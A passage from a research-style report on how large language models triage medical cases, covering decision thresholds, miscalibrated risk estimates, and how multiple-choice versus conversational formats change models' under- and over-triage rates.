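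In the triage study, a rule of saying yes above the recovered threshold reproduced about 80% to 100% of each configuration's decisions. This supports using a single ratio, though some of the agreement probably comes from easy cases where many thresholds would give the same answer.

Most of the configurations had poorly calibrated probabilities, so a model that applies a stated ratio exactly to its own probabilities can still use the wrong threshold. As with doctors who misjudge risk, a model that overstates the odds fivefold would turn a stated ratio of 10 into an effective ratio of 50. Choosing the threshold on local cases, as described in the previous section, avoids this error.

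### Letters and conversations

The form of the answer can change how cautious a model appears. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variations. The models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes 17% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten vignettes with a single letter.

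The judges scored every free-text error as a recommendation to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high. Across all the vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care depend on information the model did not yet have. A single cost ratio can't be inferred from such advice until the patient replies.

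The physician who audited the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go to the emergency department. Excluding the asthma cases would lower the original study's under-triage rate from 52% to 16% (5 of 32 responses). However, three physicians had agreed on the original label after consulting clinical guidelines, so one physician's disagreement doesn't prove it wrong.

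*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of format in a much larger set of cases. It tested 12 models on 527 cases with one clear answer on the same four-level scale. Each pair of figures gives the multiple-choice result first, then the conversational result.

| Model | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.5% and 28.6% | 5.5% and 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% and 17.8% | 14.2% and 4.9% |
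| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% and 25.6% | 7.7% and 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% and 14.0% | 25.1% and 8.0% |

All 12 models under-triaged more and over-triaged less in conversation, so a cost ratio recovered from yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers may be too high for a chatbot that talks to patients. The table suggests that some of ChatGPT Health's tendency not to send people to hospital came from the underlying model. In the multiple-choice format, GPT-5-mini under-triaged three times as often as it over-triaged, while GPT-5.4 did the opposite.

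Research on smaller models may explain the effect of format. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, studied two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. A simple classifier could detect an emergency from this activity as the model processed the case, with an ROC area of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. The emergency was harder to detect when the model chose a letter. These models can apparently represent an emergency without the answer fully reflecting it, though the larger commercial models may work differently.

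Newer models seem to miss fewer emergencies. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, performs substantially better than GPT-5.3 Instant on health evaluations that include whether a model refers patients to urgent care when it should. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on questions about breathing problems. In the high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, with 50 responses from each. Researchers cannot tell from such error rates whether a model is better at recognising emergencies or just sends patients to hospital at a lower level of risk. They would need to ask the newer models for probabilities as well as decisions.
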